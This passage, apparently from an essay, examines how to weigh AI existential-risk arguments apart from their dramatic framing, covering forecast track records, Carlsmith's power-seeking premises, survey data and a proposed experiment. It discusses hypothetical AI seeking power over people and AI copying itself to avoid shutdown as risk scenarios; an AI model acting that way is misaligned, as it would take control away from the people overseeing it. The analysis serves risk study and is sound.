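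Other scorers reach different results because they chose different forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" predictions. By August it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are probably bolder than average, so they should fail more often.

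One-year forecasts of AI progress have been fairly good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median was also close on most other tests, though it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd mostly measured longer forecasts, in which a small error in the growth rate has more time to build up.

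Discounting bold claims about AI was right in 1965, but anyone who discounted them as heavily in early 2025 expected too little progress. Neither period provides a permanent rule, though the recent record does refute the simplistic version of the outside view, which holds that people always exaggerate what AI will soon be able to do.

### Accuracy about progress and accuracy about catastrophe

People who predicted rapid AI progress may also seem more trustworthy about its danger. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Since superforecasters have been worse at predicting progress, perhaps they should raise their estimate.

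Whether forecasters should raise their estimates of catastrophe after AI's recent progress in mathematics depends on how they arrived at them. Ignoring catastrophes from weaker AI, the chance of catastrophe is the chance that very powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that one forecaster put these at 20% and 2%, for a total of 0.4%. If recent progress persuades her to raise the first figure to 80%, her total rises to 1.6%. Another forecaster might have reached 0.4% because he thought powerful AI was almost certain to arrive and people were almost certain to control it. He has no reason to revise his estimate, because mathematics tests don't measure how well people can control such systems.

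Todd's own scores show that a forecaster can underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about its effects on people. Like most forecasters, he expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now. He was right, even though AI's abilities grew much faster than he had expected.

Questions about progress are also much easier to score, because they are numerous, they have deadlines, and a test result settles them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at such traditional questions. It adds that nobody has yet established how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions about how one event would change the chance of another. "How much would a pause reduce the chance of losing control?" is a conditional question. Companies will either pause or not, so nobody will be able to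 compare the two outcomes.

Predictions about nuclear weapons show that someone can be right about a technology and still wrong about the catastrophe. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that, without an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons, China and several other states would have the bomb within six years, and some of the world's bombs would go off within ten. China tested its first bomb in 1964. Governments agreed on some restrictions that decade, but the arms race continued, and no nuclear bomb has gone off in war or by accident since 1945.

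## Methods for judging an argument apart from its form

C. P. Snow's audience in 1960 could not check whether his warning about nuclear weapons was right, but they could have asked separately whether more countries would get the bomb and whether one would then go off. Splitting an argument into parts directs attention to what it depends on instead of how it sounds. Readers can also vary the wording, choose comparisons in advance, ask what would change people's minds, or have someone else rewrite the text. Each of these methods has different weaknesses.

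### Number the premises and multiply

To take an argument apart:

1. Write each premise as a sentence that could be false by itself.
2. Put the best evidence for and against it alongside.
3. Give it a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.
4. Multiply the probabilities, and compare the result with the figure you would have given without the list.
5. Add something for ways of reaching the same outcome that skip a premise.

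The best-known example is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's worry is that AI with the wrong aims would try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any aim. In 2023 a group of superforecasters gave their own figures for the same premises, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

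| Premise (assuming those above it) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power than to build AI that will, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
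| Some deployed AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, even though the totals suggest that they found the whole story far-fetched. Multiplying the first four premises gives about 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters, so they nearly agree about a disaster costing as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. They disagree about whether such a disaster would become total. The superforecasters might have been discounting a claim that sounded apocalyptic, or they might have had good reasons to think people would recover control. Readers can't tell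 which from the figures, but they can see where to look for the reasons. The last premise is partly a moral question, as Carlsmith points out, so forecasting skill helps less with it.

In the plain and dramatic versions of the AI risk argument, the 10% chance of losing control combines several premises. Carlsmith assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.40 to his third, fourth and fifth premises, which multiply to a similar figure, 10.4%. Separating the premises lets a reader who thinks 10% is too high say which premise they doubt. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument further by separating the claim that AI will have the wrong goals from the claim that it will seek power to achieve them. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other.

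### How a chain of premises can mislead

Multiplying gives too low an answer if people forget that the premises are connected. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is either hard or easy to control, and that each is equally likely. Three premises each have an 80% chance of being true if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each premise taken alone has a 50% chance, and 0.5³ is 12.5%. But the chance that all three are true is:

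0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

If the first premise turns out to be true, that is evidence that control is hard, which should raise the reader's estimates for the next two. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people rarely raise these later estimates enough, even when they know they should. He adds that people avoid assigning probabilities near 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

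The superforecasters may have had this problem. Their overall estimate was 1%, five times what their figures for the six separate premises imply. But those figures are medians, and the median answers to different questions can come from different people, so the gap is not clear evidence of a mistake.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the conclusion. Carlsmith mentions that someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. AI Impacts lists routes that do not require AI to seek power, such as people handing over more and more decisions because AI makes better ones. A reader cannot simply add up the probabilities of its ten arguments, because several describe the same scenario in different terms.

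Some critics, including Nate Soares, think Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is set up backwards, because it lists the steps that lead to catastrophe when a good outcome also needs many things to go right. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares gives the premises of a three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by Eli Lifland, objects that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe rather than how they might reach a state in which one is very unlikely.

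Whether an argument multiplies the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival can matter more than any single probability. If five things each have an 80% chance of happening, the probability of catastrophe is 33% when catastrophe requires all five, but 67% when survival does. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had reached 2.6% by multiplying five stages, ridicules the method by dividing survival into separate years. By that method, a 99% chance of surviving each year gives humanity only a 37% chance of surviving a century.

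Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. AI may never become extremely powerful, either because the science stalls or because people ban it. If it does become powerful, it may have harmless goals, or people may be able to detect and disable systems with harmful ones. A catastrophe happens only if all four fail. The risk is 6% if each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, and 41% if each has a 20% chance. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a response to the paper, points out that this approach reverses the usual starting assumption that humanity will survive.

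A list of premises is also a kind of framing, even if it looks like arithmetic. A reader can reduce the problem by writing the argument twice, once for catastrophe and once for survival, and adjusting the figures until the two probabilities add up to 100%. Carlsmith tried this and got 5% for catastrophe and 95% for survival, but he doubted that it had removed much bias because he had grown used to the original six premises.

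Giving a range for each premise is more honest than giving one figure, but it can tempt people to report the typical risk when a decision should rest on the average. If nine out of ten equally plausible sets of figures give a 1% risk and the tenth gives 50%, the average risk is 5.9%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest entry, Bates modelled the uncertainty in each step but argued that averages mislead here, and arrived at a best estimate of 1.6%.

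### Swap the subject, then the wording

A reader can test their reaction to apocalyptic form by keeping the form and changing the subject. This is the dramatic version of the AI risk argument, rewritten about an imaginary comet:

> A comet is racing towards the Sun, and one team of astronomers gives it a 35–65% chance of breaking up before 2028. The break-up would be a turning point in history, because nothing like it has ever threatened us. No existing method can reliably deflect the pieces. Once they scatter, there is a 10% chance that civilisation ends for ever.

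The risk in both texts is 3.5% to 6.5%. Someone who would want governments to act on the comet but not on AI cannot be objecting to apocalyptic form, because both texts have it. They may have a good reason based on the evidence, such as trusting the astronomers more because comets obey well-understood laws. Someone who dismisses both texts should ask whether they doubt the figures or just dislike the tone.

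The same test works for hopeful claims. If the AI text ended with "a 10% chance that humanity permanently ends disease", a reader who wanted proof of the danger should want equally good proof of that claim.

A reader can test the effect of wording by comparing a dramatic and a plain version of the same argument about AI risk. They read the dramatic version, write down how probable they find its conclusion and which premise they find weakest, and do the same with the plain version a few weeks later. If the probability has changed but their opinion of every premise is the same, the wording is a likely cause.

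One person's answers to a swap test are too unstable to measure bias well. Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind, so a reader who moves from 5% to 8% has learned very little. People also remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. Having two friends read one version each avoids the memory problem, but they probably disagreed to begin with. Changing the subject has a further drawback, because no two subjects have equally good evidence. Swap tests are more useful for making readers state their reasons than for measuring their bias.

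### Choose the comparisons before counting

The base rate for AI catastrophe depends so heavily on the reference class that a reader can get almost any answer by choosing the class after seeing the cases. It is safer to write down several classes, decide what would count as a success in each, and only then look up the cases. The reader should report every result.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study of people who disagreed about AI, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, shows the value of judging an argument apart from its form. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Those concerned about AI started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Each side had a comparison that favoured its own conclusion.

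The rate also depends on which cases are counted, and it is far higher for encounters between humans and large mammals than for every pair of species. Humans helped to wipe out large mammals on most continents, but many smaller animals did well. AI Impacts points out that elephants do not dominate beetles, despite being much more intelligent, and Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees and mice. One of the concerned participants lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out since humans appeared, which is how the method should work.

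To apply this to the five premises of the AI risk argument, a reader could replace "AI" with "a new technology" and ask a friend for comparisons, which might include new weapons, invasive species and industries that grew faster than their safety rules. Suppose the reader then counts cases and finds rates of 0.5%, 5% and 30% in three classes. Weights of 50%, 40% and 10% would give a combined figure of about 5%. Reversing the first and last weights would give 17%, so the reader also has to set the weights before counting.

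Most readers already know how doomsday predictions have turned out, so they cannot choose them as a reference class without knowing the answer. Choosing a class in advance also doesn't show that it is relevant. If the results range from 0.5% to 30%, past cases may offer little guidance, and the argument may have to be judged on its premises.

### Ask what would change each side's mind

Marc Andreessen asked how anyone would know that the danger from AI was getting close. People who give warnings should be able to name an observation that would make them less worried, and sceptics should be able to name one that would make them more worried. Their answers also have to be consistent with what they believe now:

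belief now = P(observed) × belief if observed + P(not observed) × belief if not observed

Suppose a reader puts the risk at 5% and sees a 30% chance that independent testers will find, by 2030, that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that finding would raise the reader's estimate to 11%, then its absence must lower the estimate to about 2.4%, because 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 2.4 is about 5. A reader who would become more worried after the finding but no less worried without it is not using the evidence properly.

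Some alarming events provide no evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster sees a 3% chance of AI catastrophe and a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. The forecaster would still say 3% after such an attack, so they would learn nothing about the larger risk from whether it happens.

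Rosenberg and colleagues tested this method in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks working with eleven people who were concerned about AI. They read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

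| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI beats human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
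| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides barely converged. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the debate.

The sceptics and the concerned participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. Much of it was about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were fairly close, but their dates for the end of human dominance were 405 years apart. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned participants were more willing to rely on.

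The organisers and participants proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Yet learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap in forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics mostly wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group's best questions were about progress in giving AI the right aims. An experiment that reassured one group might therefore matter little to the other.

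The study has limits as a test of rational debate. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The main question also counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. If AI took permanent control but left billions of people alive in a working economy, what the AI risk argument predicts would have happened, but it would not count as a catastrophe in the study.

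Asking people for their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds, helps them find their disagreement more than end it. People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Following peers could be sensible if trusted colleagues would change their minds only after seeing new evidence, but it could also be conformity.

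### Have somebody else rewrite the argument

Readers who dislike an argument's tone can ask another person or a language model to rewrite the argument plainly. The rewriter should list the premises, dates and probabilities before changing any wording. A third person, or a model in a new conversation, then makes the same kind of list from the new text alone. Any difference between the lists points to something the rewriting changed.

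The table shows how the dramatic AI text could survive this process or lose its content.

| Claim | Faithful rewriting | Softened rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A 35–65% chance of success before 2028 | Success is possible in the coming years |
| Methods | Current methods do not reliably give AI the intended aims | Methods are still improving |
| Outcome | A 10% chance that people permanently lose control | There may be challenges for human oversight |

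Every sentence in the last column sounds reasonable, and most are probably true. But a reader could not use them to calculate the risk, or even learn that the loss might be permanent.

Plain wording can also expose a weak argument. One argument on AI Impacts' list is that AI will have very large effects, and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. This might sound impressive in a story about humanity's last invention, but stating it as two premises makes it easier to think of the reply AI Impacts gives, that electricity also has enormous effects and nobody considers power companies an existential risk.

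The rewriter may introduce a new bias. A language model might tone down anything alarming or add reassurance that the original lacked, and the company that trained it has an interest in how people see AI. A human editor who wants to help the argument can fix its flaws without saying so. Even careful researchers can change the content by accident, as Hou and colleagues did when one of their edited texts mentioned companies and the other did not. Comparing lists catches a missing date or number fairly well, but not a change of emphasis.

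### An experiment that would answer the question

These procedures help individual readers, but they cannot show whether apocalyptic framing biases people in general. For that, researchers would need to vary the framing and the strength of the argument separately, which makes four groups, or *cells*:

| | Strong argument | Weak argument |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | A | B |
| Apocalyptic wording | C | D |

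Each participant would read one of four texts, chosen at random. All four would have the same premises and probabilities, such as a 35–65% chance that companies succeed and a 10% chance of then losing control. The strong argument would conclude that the overall risk is 3.5–6.5%. The weak one would conclude that catastrophe is more likely than not, which does not follow. Participants would then rate from 0 to 100 how well the reasons supported the conclusion. This design avoids the problem in Field's experiment, whose passages differed in author and content as well as tone.

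The most important result would be the difference of differences:

(A − B) − (C − D)

One method is to measure how much higher people rate a strong argument than a weak one, first with plain wording and then with apocalyptic wording. If apocalyptic wording lowered both ratings by ten points, the gap would stay the same, which would suggest that people had changed their threshold for accepting an argument. A narrower gap would mean that they were worse at telling the strong argument from the weak one. A wider gap would mean that they were better at it, perhaps because the dramatic wording made them read more carefully.

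The experiment would need to be large. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of differences of 0.2 standard deviations, using the usual 5% significance level. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, this would mean, for example, that the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. The number of people in each cell is:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 784

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 4 reflects the four averages that the result combines, each with its own sampling error. Four cells of 784 people make 3,136 in total. If about 9% failed a reading test, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment, the researchers would have to recruit roughly 3,460. The same sample could detect a smaller change in the average rating, about 0.1 standard deviations, because that comparison has half of the participants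 on each side.

Yes-or-no answers would make the result harder to interpret, because the gap between the acceptance rates for stronger and weaker arguments can shrink even when people have only become stricter overall. Researchers using such answers should compare d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, and would need more participants.

The researchers would need more than one pair of strong and weak arguments, because the weak argument in a single pair might fail for some peculiar reason, as the music argument in AI Impacts' poll may have done. Some pairs could differ in arithmetic and others in evidence. For example, a weak argument might use AI's mathematics scores as proof that nobody could control it. If framing affected some pairs much more than others, the researchers would need more pairs as well as more people.

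Sceptics and people worried about AI should agree before a study on which arguments are weak, or the losing side will blame its materials. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes this kind of joint design as a way to resolve scientific disputes. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experience suggests that we shouldn't expect the two sides to agree about AI afterwards.

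The experiment should also include optimistic claims, to test whether people treat hope and fear alike. Four more cells could replace the 10% chance of losing control with a 10% chance of ending most disease, in both wordings and with both strong and weak arguments. This would double the total to 6,272 people, enough to look for a 0.2 effect within each set of arguments but not to tell whether the two effects differ by 0.2. That comparison uses eight averages instead of four, so it would need 1,568 people in each of eight cells, or 12,544 in total. With 6,272, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.28 or more.

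### Dates and stakes that belong to the argument

Readers can judge the rest of the argument separately from its date, but they need the date to decide what to do about the risk. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because many readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were true, and says that the main arguments do not depend on any particular period. Leaving out the first premise, that the AI Carlsmith describes becomes possible by 2070, gives the risk if it does become possible, which is about 8% on Carlsmith's figures. A reader can judge that number without thinking about deadlines.

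The scale of the claim is just as hard to remove. A trillion dollars of damage is easier to discuss calmly than the permanent loss of human control, but it is a different outcome with a different probability. The proposed experiment would have the same limit, because even its plain texts would include the claim that people could permanently lose control of AI that might exist before 2028. It could show whether language about a ticking clock and a turning point in history changes how people weigh that claim, but not how they would weigh the same reasons if less were at stake.
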